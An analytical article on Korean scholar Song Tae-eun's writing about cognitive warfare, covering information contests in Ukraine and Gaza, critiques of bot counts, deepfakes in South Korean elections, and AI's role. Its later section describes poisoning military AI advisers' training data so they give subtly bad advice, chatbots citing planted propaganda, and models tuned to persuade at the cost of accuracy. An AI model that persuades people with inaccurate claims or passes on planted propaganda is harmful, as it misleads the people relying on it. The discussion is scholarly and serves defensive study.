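# Song Tae-eun on AI, information warfare and emerging-technology security in Korea

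## Song Tae-eun's career and her definition of cognitive warfare

Song Tae-eun (송태은) is a South Korean international relations scholar who studies how governments use information, digital platforms and artificial intelligence to influence the decisions of other societies. She teaches at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, part of the Foreign Ministry, and writes policy reports for the academy's research arm, the Institute of Foreign Affairs and National Security (IFANS). Much of her recent work concerns cognitive warfare (인지전), which roughly means attacks on how an enemy's public and leaders perceive and think. NATO and Chinese military writers also use the term, but there is no common understanding of what it means.

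### Career and writings

*Tae-Eun Song*, an undated profile from the Brussels research centre CSDS, describes her as an assistant professor in the academy's Department of International Security and Unification Studies. She held the same title in September 2024 and April 2025. She has a master's degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a doctorate in international relations from Seoul National University. She sits on the advisory committee of the South Korean military's Cyber Operations Command and directs research for two scholarly committees on cybersecurity. The army's headquarters and its Training and Doctrine Command have commended her.

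These posts put her close to officials, but her writing is not government policy, and much of it reads like advice from someone who thinks the government is behind. In September 2024 she said the country still needed a communication system spanning all ministries. In an April 2025 lecture at Chung-Ang University in Seoul, covered in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Cyber and Cognitive Warfare in the Digital Age* (2025), she told students that South Korea lacked cybersecurity resources, organisational capacity and coordination. Her work is good evidence of which ideas circulate near the ministry and the cyber command, but showing that Seoul has adopted one of them requires other evidence, such as a law, a strategy document or a budget line.

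Her publications since 2019 follow one subject under several names.

| Year | Work | Her name for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Journal article on Russia's cyber propaganda and the West's response | Psychological warfare; "sharp power" |
| 2021 | Journal article on its goals and tactics as a hybrid threat | Cyber psychological warfare |
| 2022 | Journal article on narratives, platforms and the contest for supporters in the Russia–Ukraine war | Information and psychological warfare |
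| 2023 | IFANS policy study on disinformation and national security | Cyber influence operations |
| 2024 | IFANS analysis of the Israel–Hamas war | Cyber cognitive warfare |
| 2024 | Magazine article on modern war and brain science | Cyber cognitive warfare |
| 2025 | Book for general readers | Cognitive warfare |

"Sharp power", in the title of her 2019 article, refers to how authoritarian states manipulate opinion abroad, in contrast to the "soft power" of attraction. That article and her 2022 one on Ukraine both appeared in the *Korean Journal of International Relations* and run to more than forty pages each. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne lists her book as *Cognitive warfare, psychological warfare tactics that hack the brain*, dated 2 June 2025 and 296 pages long. Three of its five chapters cover emotion, motivation and the reading of brains, and include a section on dopamine and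 dating. The other two cover disinformation, narrative and AI, the subjects of her academic articles.

### What she means by cognitive warfare

Song (2024) defined cognitive warfare in *현대 전쟁의 사이버 인지전과 뇌과학의 무기화* ("Cyber cognitive warfare in modern war and the weaponisation of brain science"), published in the magazine of SPRI, a Korean software policy institute. She described it as a form of war that attacks the enemy's process of cognition. The attacker tries to influence how individuals, the public and the military command perceive and think, so that the enemy decides and acts in the attacker's favour.

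She names three effects of an attack. It can divide the enemy from its allies and friends by setting them against each other or getting them to pursue different interests. It can distract the enemy from its objective by raising a real or imagined threat or issue. It can also overload the enemy with so much information that it cannot pick out what matters. The ultimate aim is to disrupt and destroy the enemy's decision-making.

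Song's definition includes both steering an enemy toward a particular choice and overloading its decision-making, and these goals conflict. Steering works only if the enemy can still make decisions. A general who can make no sense of his reports will not reliably order the retreat his opponent wants, and may instead freeze or guess wildly. Paralysis often suits the attacker, which is perhaps how Song would reconcile the two goals, but she does not say so. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 research report from NATO's chief scientist, is less strict, allowing that an attacker may set out to change behaviour without necessarily knowing what the change will be.

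Song relates several older terms to cognitive warfare. Psychological operations try to break the enemy's morale and will to resist, and to strengthen the resolve of one's own side and its allies. Information operations, which she calls the most important part of cognitive warfare, collect information about the enemy and seek an information advantage on the battlefield. She uses "cyber influence operation" (영향공작) for a state's peacetime effort to influence opinion in another country and so improve its own diplomatic or military position. These operations are typically covert and organised, and often involve disinformation (허위조작정보), which is false information made or spread to deceive, as distinct from misinformation (허위정보), which lacks that intent. All of these can be part of a hybrid threat, which is coordinated military and non-military pressure, from cyberattacks to false stories, that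 usually stays below the level of open war.

Song's peacetime category includes state-backed disinformation. She writes that it spreads through AI algorithms in an organised, fast and concentrated way, and so amounts in effect to cyber terrorism or a cyberattack. She adds that Western governments regard it as a challenge to their sovereignty, and that it is a joint matter for the armed forces and the intelligence services. A government that accepts this reasoning will want to be sure it can tell an influence operation from a foreign opinion it dislikes.

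### Why the newer word spread

Song says outright that psychological warfare and cognitive warfare are in effect almost the same concept. So why did people switch words?

According to Song, the internet and social media have made cognitive warfare easier because they carry messages across borders instantly and to much larger audiences. A state in a dispute can more easily sway opinion around the world or inside the rival country, and so obtain friendlier foreign or military policies. States can now do at any time what they once did mainly in wartime. Song also points to AI, because algorithms make it easy to produce material, build a narrative (a story that gives events a meaning and assigns blame) and deliver it quickly to a mass audience.

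Both plausibly explain why the activity grew, but they explain the new name less well. Radio and television also multiplied audiences, and armies still called the work psychological warfare. Adoption by institutions probably explains the name better. Frank Hoffman, in Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), credits China's People's Liberation Army with introducing the term over a decade ago. Song says that NATO, alarmed by Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, advanced military research on the subject faster than anyone else.

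Her view that the two concepts differ little is close to that of the term's critics. Armstrong (2025) argued in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* that the term suggests a new evolution in warfare that does not exist. By his account, George Kennan and other Americans had worked out the idea at the start of the Cold War and called it political warfare. Giordano (2026), who worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018, takes the opposite view in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* and denies that cognitive warfare is merely "PSYOPS with better tools". He argues that its target has grown from particular messages and platforms to whole social systems: networks of trust, identities and the legitimacy of institutions. For him, success means a lasting change in how people judge risks or whether they will support military action.

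That looks like a difference in ambition more than in kind, since Cold War propagandists also wanted lasting change. Giordano's better argument is that cognitive warfare includes techniques that act directly on the brain, which no leaflet or broadcast does. Song also discusses neuroscience in her article and predicts that attackers would rather strike the brain itself if they could. Her "almost the same" therefore fits cognitive warfare as states practise it now, but not the form she expects it to take.

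### Attack or persuasion?

Song's core definition of cognitive warfare can include ordinary psychological operations, because she treats the two concepts as nearly identical. Suppose an army surrounds an enemy battalion and drops leaflets telling the soldiers, accurately, that no relief is coming and that prisoners will get food and medical care. The leaflets meet the definition because they influence the enemy's perceptions to produce a decision that favours the sender. But they need not divide allies, or distract or overload anyone, and they don't destroy a decision-making process, since the soldiers decide with better information than they had before.

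A foreign ministry practises public diplomacy when it openly pays for broadcasts, exchanges and advertisements to make voters in another country friendlier to a defence agreement. If that country is a friend, Song's wartime definition excludes the campaign because there is no enemy. Her account of peacetime operations requires only another country's opinion as the target and a diplomatic or military gain, so public diplomacy would fit it if she did not specify *disturbing* (교란) foreign opinion. She does not say how disturbing opinion differs from changing it. A government whose voters are won over by a foreign campaign will be tempted to call that disturbance, as Pyongyang would surely do with accurate South Korean news broadcasts.

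A covert false story is easy to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. For example, a state might use fake accounts to spread an invented report that an ally is about to withdraw its troops. This divides allies, hides the source and leads people to make decisions based on a false premise.

So the definition covers both the clear case and the truthful leaflet. Whether it covers public diplomacy depends on how one verb is read. The words "enemy" and "attack" mostly determine what counts as cognitive warfare, but both assume what the definition is meant to decide.

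Cognitive warfare, as Song uses the term, need not involve falsehood. She allows that a distraction may be real, and she counts Ukraine's messaging, which Western disclosures of Russian military information made more persuasive, as cognitive warfare. Krewson (2025) similarly argues in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* that factual content can still mislead when emotional framing and algorithms make a view look more widely shared than it is. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's report of her April 2025 lecture, Song described cognitive warfare more narrowly, as manipulation of perception through orchestrated disinformation, social division and psychological pressure. That description is closer to the everyday sense of an attack, though "psychological pressure" would still cover the leaflet.

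In Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), Tanna Krewson, who was the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke propose a test based on purpose. An act is cognitive warfare if its primary objective includes how people think, and not only what they think. A commander who bombs a bridge to stop supplies may also frighten the population, but the strike counts as cognitive warfare only if he chose the bridge for what its loss would mean to them. The test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know the purpose. Small Wars Journal's *The Black Box Problem in Cognitive Warfare* (2026) describes a similar difficulty on the victim's side, where analysts can observe the information people received and how they behaved, but can only infer the thinking in between.

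Krewson and Clarke propose two rules for NATO's own conduct that distinguish better between the three cases. A state should not pretend to be someone else before audiences entitled to know who is speaking, and it should deceive only military opponents. The leaflet and the open campaign follow these rules, but the false story does not, at least when it reaches civilians. The rules cover legitimate behaviour and do not define cognitive warfare, but outsiders can sometimes check whether a state follows them, for instance by tracing fake accounts to their owners. Adding concealment or deception to Song's definition would bring it closer to what most people mean by an attack, but it would also exclude some of what she now counts.

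In *A Study of Cognitive Warfare and Ethical Issues*, Kim and Yoon (2023) of the Korea Military Academy argued that just war theory, the traditional thinking on when and how states may fight, cannot judge every part of cognitive warfare, and that the field needs new ethical criteria. The term "cognitive warfare" cannot provide those criteria, because it covers both honest leaflets and forged reports.

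### NATO and the sixth domain

Song draws on NATO for the idea that the human mind is becoming a domain of military operations. She writes that NATO research in 2016 and 2017 gave rise to the view that it would be the sixth, after land, sea, air, cyberspace and space. The chief scientist's report dates the proposal to 2020, when the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that plans for future warfare, suggested that the Alliance consider a "Human Domain".

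The sixth domain remained a suggestion. NATO still recognises five, and the NATO scientists treat cognitive warfare as an effect that cuts across all of them. Their report is not an official statement of the Alliance's position, but it is consistent with Hoffman's finding in 2025 that there was no agreement that a human or cognitive domain exists. Song's wording is still accurate, because she spoke only of a view that had emerged. Readers who cite her for the claim that NATO has a sixth domain overstate what she said.

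In September 2024, Song expected NATO's Military Committee to give the concept final approval that year. That was a little early, since Krewson and Clarke, writing in September 2026, call the concept "recently approved" and cite a text dated 2025. More than twenty member nations contributed to it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation.

In an exploratory version of its definition, quoted by 360isr in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, NATO described cognitive warfare as a set of activities that affect attitudes and behaviour, coordinated with other instruments of power. The approved text instead calls it "the fight for cognitive superiority", a contest that spans peace, crisis and war and includes both military and civilian activity. Krewson and Clarke insist on the difference between the contest and the tools used in it. Propaganda and psychological operations are tools that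 states use in cognitive warfare, just as a torpedo is a tool used in submarine warfare.

Song's definition is closer to the older version, because she treats cognitive warfare as something one side does to another. Her wording is more useful to an analyst, who can ask who attacked whom, by what means and with what result. NATO's wording suits a planner who wants several branches of the armed forces to work toward one effect, but it sets few limits on what counts as cognitive warfare, and the term was already spreading to more subjects. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* finds it attached to the conflict with Iran, North Korea's nuclear strategy and an article on religion in the journal *Pastoral Psychology*.

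Krewson and Clarke report that NATO's doctrine for psychological operations now cites cognitive warfare by name, the first of its strategic communications doctrines to do so. Strategic communication here means the coordinated use of messages and actions across an organisation to serve its aims. Member nations have not yet committed to most of the capabilities that NATO planners have requested for it, and Krewson and Clarke concede that the evidence for influence operations of any kind is thin.

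## Her analysis of information warfare in Ukraine and Gaza

Song argues that the contest for opinion was won in Ukraine by the government, which had powerful and well-informed supporters, and in Gaza by Hamas, an armed group fighting Israel, which had an organised communications system. Her argument about Ukraine depends on who controlled information and the networks that carried it, while her argument about Gaza relies heavily on counts of social media posts.

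### Three contests in Ukraine

Song's main study of the Ukraine war dates from 2022. The National Assembly Library in Seoul lists it under the English title *Information and psychological warfare of 2022 Russia-Ukraine War*, with a subtitle that names three contests: narratives, digital platforms and "convening power". The Korean phrase for "convening power" (세 모으기) means gathering others to one's side.

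Her references give an idea of what each contest involves. On narratives, she cites Vladimir Putin's 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, Russia Today's reports of "genocide" in the Donbas, coverage of Volodymyr Zelensky's defiant videos from Kyiv, and a report that the "Ghost of Kyiv", a celebrated Ukrainian fighter pilot, never existed. On platforms, she cites the European Union's order to remove Russian state media from search results and Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite service. On support abroad, she cites an American poll showing wide confidence in Zelensky.

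More than half of the 76 references are press articles, all of which she consulted no later than August 2022. The rest are mostly military manuals, official documents and academic work. The paper looks like a qualitative case study of the war's first months, which can show what each side tried to do but is weaker evidence of whether audiences changed their minds.

She cites two political scientists, James Fearon and Harrison Wagner, who treat war as a failure of bargaining. In Fearon's theory, rivals may fight because each has private knowledge of its own strength and reasons to bluff about it. Publishing an aggressor's plans removes some of that private knowledge. The American disclosures didn't prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and another of her references reports Joe Biden's complaint that Zelensky "didn't want to hear" the warnings. The disclosures probably gained most of their persuasive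 force on 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded as Washington had predicted.

### Why she gives Ukraine the advantage

In her 2024 article, Song offers three reasons for the common judgement that Ukraine had the upper hand. First, Western governments released sensitive information about the battlefield and the Russian military early, which made Ukraine's messages more convincing and helped it in the fighting. Second, Western companies had a near-monopoly on internet and social media platforms, which put Russia at a technical disadvantage in spreading its narratives. Third, Meta and Google closed the pages of the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS and blocked updates to their apps. She calls this blocking effective but gives no audience figures from before and after it.

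All three reasons concern what the West did, but Ukrainians deserve more of the credit. Chatham House, the London think tank, finds little evidence that Russia's intensive influence efforts inside Ukraine have had much strategic effect since February 2022. It attributes this partly to the length of the conflict, which had already made Ukrainians familiar with the methods. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online manipulation, interviewed nearly two dozen Ukrainian practitioners for *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (2024), its study of the country's best practices.

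Chatham House also judges that Russia has had success against Western countries. This is awkward for Song's argument, because the companies' blocking should have worked best there. Yanchenko and Humprecht (2025), in *Strategic Narratives on Social Media*, a study of 93,217 Facebook and Instagram posts in seven European countries, describe one way around a block. Russian officials and state media often originate a narrative, which people and organisations in Europe then adopt and bring into national debate. A local politician can therefore still repeat RT's story after its page is closed.

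### Cyberattacks before the invasion

Song treats cyberattacks as part of information warfare because information operations need access to the networks that carry information, so those networks become targets. Her main example is the malware attack on the American satellite company Viasat an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. She calls it the largest wartime cyberattack in history and says Russia chose Viasat because Ukraine's army used its service to command troops.

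According to Viasat's incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. They then sent commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands went offline across Europe, including most of those active in Ukraine.

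Viasat says the attack hit a consumer service and spared the government users it managed directly. But distributors sold much of the service, and Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) describes contracts, reviewed by Reuters, which show that the network had connected Ukrainian military and police units. Song's explanation of the target is therefore plausible. The effect on command is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, had spoken of a "really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean military communications. He later explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, used satellite links only as a backup, and could still coordinate.

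Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, and that a backup matters a great deal once the enemy jams the radios. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concludes that jamming gave Russia a tactical edge in the battle for Kyiv and that the Viasat attack may have worsened Ukrainian communications, though nobody has confirmed this.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reported that, in her April 2025 lecture, Song cited Microsoft's Tom Burt for the view that the invasion really began on 23 February, with an attack on over 300 Ukrainian systems. Burt, interviewed by Michigan Public (2022), described an attack on 300 systems in government agencies and private companies about ten hours before the missiles. Microsoft's *The world's first hybrid war* (2022) gives the number as "hundreds". The attackers used a wiper, malware that deletes data.

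Her figure is about right, and cyberattacks did come before the conventional assault, but it is harder to establish how much they mattered. According to Carnegie, the victims of the deletion attacks reportedly suffered only limited disruption, and the number and impact of Russia's destructive cyberattacks fell sharply within weeks. Carnegie acknowledges that the opening attacks may have added to the general chaos, which is the closest the attacks came to cognitive warfare in Song's sense.

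### Her account of the Israel–Hamas war

Song's account suggests that Western ownership of the platforms did not decide these contests. She holds that Israel did badly, and the first count she cites covers Instagram, X and YouTube, all American. One likely reason the two wars differed is that Russia relied on a few known state outlets, which companies could easily block, whereas messages favourable to the Palestinians came from a great many accounts in many countries.

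In her 2024 magazine article, Song says that Israel, although the first victim, faced harsh international criticism partly because its air strikes killed civilians in Gaza, but also largely because of Hamas's cognitive warfare. Israel began strongly, buying advertisements that told European audiences about its dead, but pro-Hamas messages then overtook Israel's in volume and speed. The article lists her IFANS analysis of the war among its sources.

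To explain how Hamas overtook a better organised opponent, Song suggests that the group may have used AI-run bot accounts more aggressively, or that Iran and other sympathetic countries in the region may have joined in. She takes the speed and number of the fake accounts as evidence that Hamas had prepared carefully before the war.

She reports these figures:

- *The Economist*, using AI to analyse posts from 7 to 23 October 2023, found four pro-Palestinian posts for every pro-Israeli one.
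- Cyabra, an Israeli company that detects fake accounts, found 312,000 pro-Hamas posts in the first two days. About 40,000 fake accounts were active, and one in four accounts supporting Hamas was a bot.
- In the last week of October, pro-Palestinian accounts made 210,000 posts and pro-Israeli accounts made 17,000.

From all this she concludes that it is no exaggeration to say that bots lead cognitive warfare on social media.

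### Checking the figures

Song writes that 312,000 posts in two days amount to one post every few minutes. The true rate is about 1.8 posts a second. Her next example, an account named Muhammad Taha, posted 616 times in the same two days, or about once every five minutes. She appears to have applied a single account's rate to the whole campaign, which makes it look about 500 times slower than it was. Cyabra's *1 in 4 Profiles Are Pro-Hamas Fake Accounts* uses the phrase "every few minutes" only for individual accounts that posted hundreds of times a day.

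Cyabra's 312,000 also includes comments, and it covers only what fake profiles wrote. It is not a total for pro-Hamas messages.

Cyabra scanned about 162,000 profiles that took part in conversations about the attacks, whichever side they were on, and classed 40,695, or one in four, as fake. Song instead reports that a quarter of the accounts supporting Hamas were fake. If all the fakes were pro-Hamas, as Cyabra's headline implies, they made up more than a quarter of pro-Hamas accounts, unless every account in the sample supported Hamas. Her error therefore probably understates her case. The remaining three-quarters also cannot all be counted as genuine supporters of the Palestinians, because they include neutral and pro-Israeli accounts.

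Song also refers to 530 million "viewers", but Cyabra counted 531 million views, and one person can account for many views. Even the number of views may be too high, because *1 in 4 social media accounts discussing Hamas right now*, Hennessey's Jerusalem Post report on Cyabra's findings, uses the phrase "potential reach", which usually means the number of people who might have seen a post. Cyabra recorded 371,000 replies and shares, or one for roughly every 1,400 views.

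The last pair of numbers matches figures in Axios's *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023). Axios counted TikTok posts worldwide that had carried #StandwithPalestine or #StandwithIsrael since 16 October and published the totals on 31 October. Song assigns the same totals to 23–30 October. She also reports a fourfold gap in followers, but Axios found that gap in views.

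### Do bots lead?

Cyabra's own numbers give reason to doubt it. The 40,695 fake profiles produced an average of about eight posts and comments each over the two days. Cyabra also analysed two million posts, pictures and videos. If all of these came from the 162,000 profiles it examined, the other accounts averaged about 14 each, so the average fake account was less active than the average real one. Cyabra doesn't say whether they did, so this is only a rough check. Still, a few hyperactive accounts like Muhammad Taha's are poor evidence of how the other 40,000 behaved.

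The classification is uncertain too. An early report by ISRAEL21c put Cyabra's count at about 30,000 fakes, just over a fifth of the accounts, and the number rose as the company continued counting. A fake profile is also not necessarily a bot, because a person can run one by hand. Song notes that some of the surge in bot activity came from people exploiting the war for money, who may have no connection with Hamas.

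Cyabra's figures leave out inauthentic posting on the other side. DFRLab's *Network of South Asian Twitter accounts spreading Israel-Palestine war disinformation* (2023) describes accounts that posted an identical claim about Hamas beheading 40 children, sometimes seconds apart.

Iranian help is a better-supported part of Song's explanation, though that help came after the first wave of posts. According to Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start*, Iran's operations were reactive at first, and it took until late October for nearly all its main influence and cyber groups to target Israel. The German Marshall Fund's *An Autocratic Opening* found that Facebook posts from Iranian state-backed pages received about four and a half times as many shares in October as in September.

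Ordinary sympathy explains a good deal without any of this, and worldwide hashtag counts partly reflect where TikTok's users live. Semafor's *Asian and Middle Eastern users tilt TikTok balance toward Palestinians* reports that users in Malaysia, a country of about 33 million people that does not recognise Israel, posted 39,000 videos with #istandwithpalestine in a month, almost four times the American total.

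Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, studied more than 280,000 American TikTok posts from October 2023 to January 2024. Pro-Israeli posting peaked after the attack and then declined, as posting does after most big news events, according to Northeastern University's *Pro-Palestinian posts significantly outnumbered pro-Israeli posts on TikTok, new Northeastern research shows*. Pro-Palestinian posting jumped in the second week, kept growing and later fell symmetrically, a pattern Edelson associates with social movements. Large numbers of people reacting to the bombing of Gaza would naturally produce that curve, though a well-run bot campaign might imitate it. Song treats civilian deaths and Hamas's messaging as separate causes of the criticism of Israel, but the deaths also gave people a reason to post.

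### Volume, reach and changed opinions

Song's figures mostly concern the number of posts, but a large number of posts may not reach a large audience or change anyone's mind. Edelson returned to the subject with Elizabeth Radway in September 2025, and their *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On* shows how far these measures can diverge.

| Source | What it covers | Posts, pro-Palestinian to pro-Israeli | Views, pro-Palestinian to pro-Israeli |
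|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, cited by Song | Instagram, X and YouTube, 7–23 October 2023 | 4 to 1 | Not given |
| Axios | One pair of hashtags, TikTok worldwide, late October 2023 | 12 to 1 | Nearly 4 to 1 |
| Semafor | The "istandwith" hashtags, TikTok in the US, one month | 1.4 to 1 | About equal |
| Northeastern University | Many hashtags, TikTok in the US, October 2023 to January 2024 | 19 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
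| Radway and Edelson | Many hashtags, TikTok, September 2025 | 17 to 1 | Nearly 5 to 1 for the average video |

The two American counts from the war's first months differ more than tenfold in the number of posts, probably because they use different hashtags and periods. The direction is consistent, but no single ratio deserves much weight. In the 2025 data, the median pro-Palestinian video had 472 views and the median pro-Israeli one 565. A few very popular videos produced the pro-Palestinian lead in average views, while most posts on both sides reached few people.

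Evidence of reach on Telegram gives Song's analysis some support. DFRLab's *In Israel-Hamas conflict, social media become tools of propaganda and disinformation* (2023) found that the Gaza Now channel grew from about 350,000 subscribers to more than 1.1 million within a week, and that average views per post rose tenfold. Those subscribers chose to follow the channel, but many may only have wanted news. Views do not prove approval either, because people also share videos to criticise them, as the BBC's *Slick videos or more 'authentic' content* points out.

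Opinion of Israel has worsened. Radway and Edelson cite an April 2025 poll in which 71% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans under 50 viewed Israel negatively, both much higher than in 2022. But they suggest that these attitudes may help explain why young users post and watch so much pro-Palestinian material, whereas Song assumes that the material shapes the attitudes. TikTok (2023), which had an obvious interest in the question, similarly argued that young Americans' sympathies were shifting before the app existed.

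Opinion has also shifted while the balance of posts stayed much the same. Radway and Edelson put the TikTok ratio at about 20 to 1 in their first study and 17 to 1 two years later. Yet Pew Research Center reported in *Negative views of Israel have become more common in some countries* (2026) that the share of South Koreans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 60% to 70% between 2025 and 2026. Repeated exposure could have a delayed effect, but events are a simpler explanation. Most interviews for the 2026 survey took place after the United States and Israel began a military campaign in Iran, according to Pew's *Most people across 36 countries have negative views of Israel* (2026).

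## How she expects AI to be used and attacked in cognitive warfare

In her 2024 magazine article, Song predicts that AI will produce and spread disinformation, read brain signals in ways that might one day let attackers act on the brain directly, and become a target itself once commanders rely on its advice. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports her prediction about disinformation and gives some support to the one about AI as a target. The attacks on the brain remain speculation.

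In a policy brief for the research centre CSDS, Song (2025) attributed the worldwide surge in cyber threats partly to AI-powered techniques, but more fundamentally to the rivalry between the United States and China and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

### Generated text and deepfakes

Song writes that people and generative AI together produce the false material that circulates about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, she listed deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) among the ways to attack the human mind in her April 2025 lecture.

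States and hired firms use AI this way. The Korean business site Bizhankook reports that OpenAI confirmed that people had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments against American support for Ukraine, and that an Israeli political campaign firm had used it to write pro-Israeli content for North Americans. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* cites Google's count of more than 57 state-backed hacking groups that use AI, including groups from North Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Daily Average of 1.62 Million Cyber Threats in Public Sector* quotes South Korea's National Intelligence Service as saying in January 2024 that it had evidence that North Korean hackers used generative AI to find targets and look up techniques, though apparently not yet in real operations.

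In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI-generated material persuades people. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model for this purpose made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most successful methods worked by getting the model to supply more information, but they also made its claims less accurate.

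That gives Song's worry a firmer basis than her bot counts do. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, whereas a foreign government must first get people's attention, and most will scroll past. Being able to generate text easily doesn't solve that problem. A July 2026 commentary from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, argues that success in cognitive warfare depends on which interpretation of events becomes established in a society, so the side with more information does not automatically win.

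### Deepfakes in the June 2026 elections

South Korea's local elections of 3 June 2026 were a good test of whether deepfakes would become common. The country bans producing, editing or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), officials struggled to enforce the ban because people often shared manipulated content in closed online spaces.

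Ahn (2026) reported in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* that the authorities had found more than 10,000 illegal AI and deepfake items during the 2025 presidential election. The government developed a detection model for the local elections. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reported that deletion requests for deepfake posts had passed 10,300 by 28 May 2026, and that officials expected the final number to exceed the presidential election's 10,510. The authorities had also apprehended 921 people for "black propaganda", meaning smears against candidates.

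Song was right that deepfakes would spread, but these figures are a poor measure of disinformation. The ban covers realistic AI material in general, so a candidate could break it with a flattering video of himself that deceives no one about a rival. Local elections also fill thousands of posts, so a total close to the presidential one means far fewer items per contest. Deletion requests also don't measure how many people watched a video or changed their vote because of it.

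They do not show foreign involvement either. The first person reported to the police over an election deepfake in 2026 was a candidate, according to OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026). Koreans do see some fakes about foreign wars. Money Today's *Fake wars created by AI infiltrate classrooms* (2026) describes teenagers uncritically accepting AI-made scenes of bombing and victims from social media. Some people who make such scenes may only want advertising money, a motive that Song acknowledges.

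### From reading the brain to attacking it

Song predicts direct attacks on the brain, partly because of advances in neuroscience. Neuroscientists can already observe which brain regions become active, and how brain waves change, when someone is sad, angry or in love.

Song then describes a possible attack in which someone records the brain waves that accompany a certain thought or action and converts them into electrical signals for AI to analyse. The attacker uses the result to direct brain waves at a person or group, changing their emotional state and triggering a particular act. She says this could become possible, but she doesn't name a weapon that does it.

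AI has made progress in analysing brain activity. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta reconstructed sentences from the brain activity of volunteers typing them. The system got about a third of the characters wrong on average when it used a large scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and about two-thirds wrong when it used scalp electrodes, which are far easier to carry around. Both results depended on cooperative volunteers sitting in a laboratory.

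Song's scenario requires altering thoughts both precisely and from a distance, which better decoding of brain signals does not make possible. Knowing which signal accompanies anger, for example, does not give anyone a way to make a stranger across a border angry. Doctors can influence mood and movement by stimulating the brain, but they do it with implanted electrodes or a magnetic coil held close to the head, and the effects are much cruder than planting a chosen decision.

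Brain-machine interfaces offer a more plausible route, because the device is already in contact with the brain. Song expects armies to develop them so that soldiers can control weapons by thought, and an enemy might tamper with them. She also counts causing malfunctions in exoskeletons, night-vision equipment and wearable health monitors as possible cognitive warfare, because this disrupts the enemy's operations. Armies already call such attacks cyberwarfare or electronic warfare. By her reasoning, cutting a telephone line would also count, and the term would no longer distinguish cognitive warfare from other kinds of warfare.

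### AI advisers as targets

Her prediction that AI will come under attack is more convincing. AI can give commanders insight, knowledge and advice, or even decide in their place. If an enemy corrupts the data such a system learned from, it may give bad advice while seeming to work normally, and the commander may make the decision the enemy wants even though nobody has lied to him. Song concludes that attempts to influence the brain will lead to attacks on AI training data. The more armies rely on teams of humans and machines, the more cognitive warfare will become an attack on the other side's algorithms.

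This fits her definition better than the broken goggles do, because it leads the enemy to make a decision that favours the attacker. Armies have also begun to rely on AI in the way she describes. CSIS notes that AI helped identify targets in the Israel–Hamas war. The general concern was present at Song's institute by May 2023, when it published IFANS's *Adversarial Attacks on AI Chatbots*, a paper on disinformation and the response of democracies.

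The available evidence mostly concerns public chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in five languages. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's November 2025 newsletter, 18% of the answers cited material from Russian intelligence agencies or from state media under EU sanctions, most often in answers about Ukrainian conscription. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes tests by the company NewsGuard in which 70% of the chatbots cited fabricated articles.

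These results show that propaganda can reach people through an AI system they trust. They don't show that anyone corrupted the system's training data, because a chatbot may find a Russian source through a web search while answering. A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing it. An army can control its own system's data more tightly than a company that trains on much of the internet, although officers presumably use public chatbots too. Song's forecast about military systems is reasonable, but these results don't test it.

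### Is state-backed disinformation a cyberattack?

Song calls state-backed disinformation a cyberattack because it spreads in an organised, fast and concentrated way. She also calls it a challenge to sovereignty because, she argues, it is meant to damage democratic institutions as well as distort opinion and stir up social conflict. In her account, it undermines trust in the government and sets off subversive movements from below, which can eventually weaken or paralyse the state. She therefore favours involving the armed forces and the intelligence services.

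She presents parts of this as the prevailing or Western view. But in her conclusion she adopts the main point, writing that South Korea's response must fundamentally start from seeing disinformation as a security threat to cyberspace.

Song's argument that disinformation amounts to a cyberattack because of how it spreads is weak. Well-run election campaigns and pop groups' fan clubs are also organised, fast and concentrated. The hackers who attacked Viasat broke into a network and disabled modems, whereas someone who posts a lie on social media uses the platform much as its owners intended. A foreign operation differs from a domestic campaign mainly in that a foreign government is secretly behind it, so Song's argument depends on being able to prove foreign origin.

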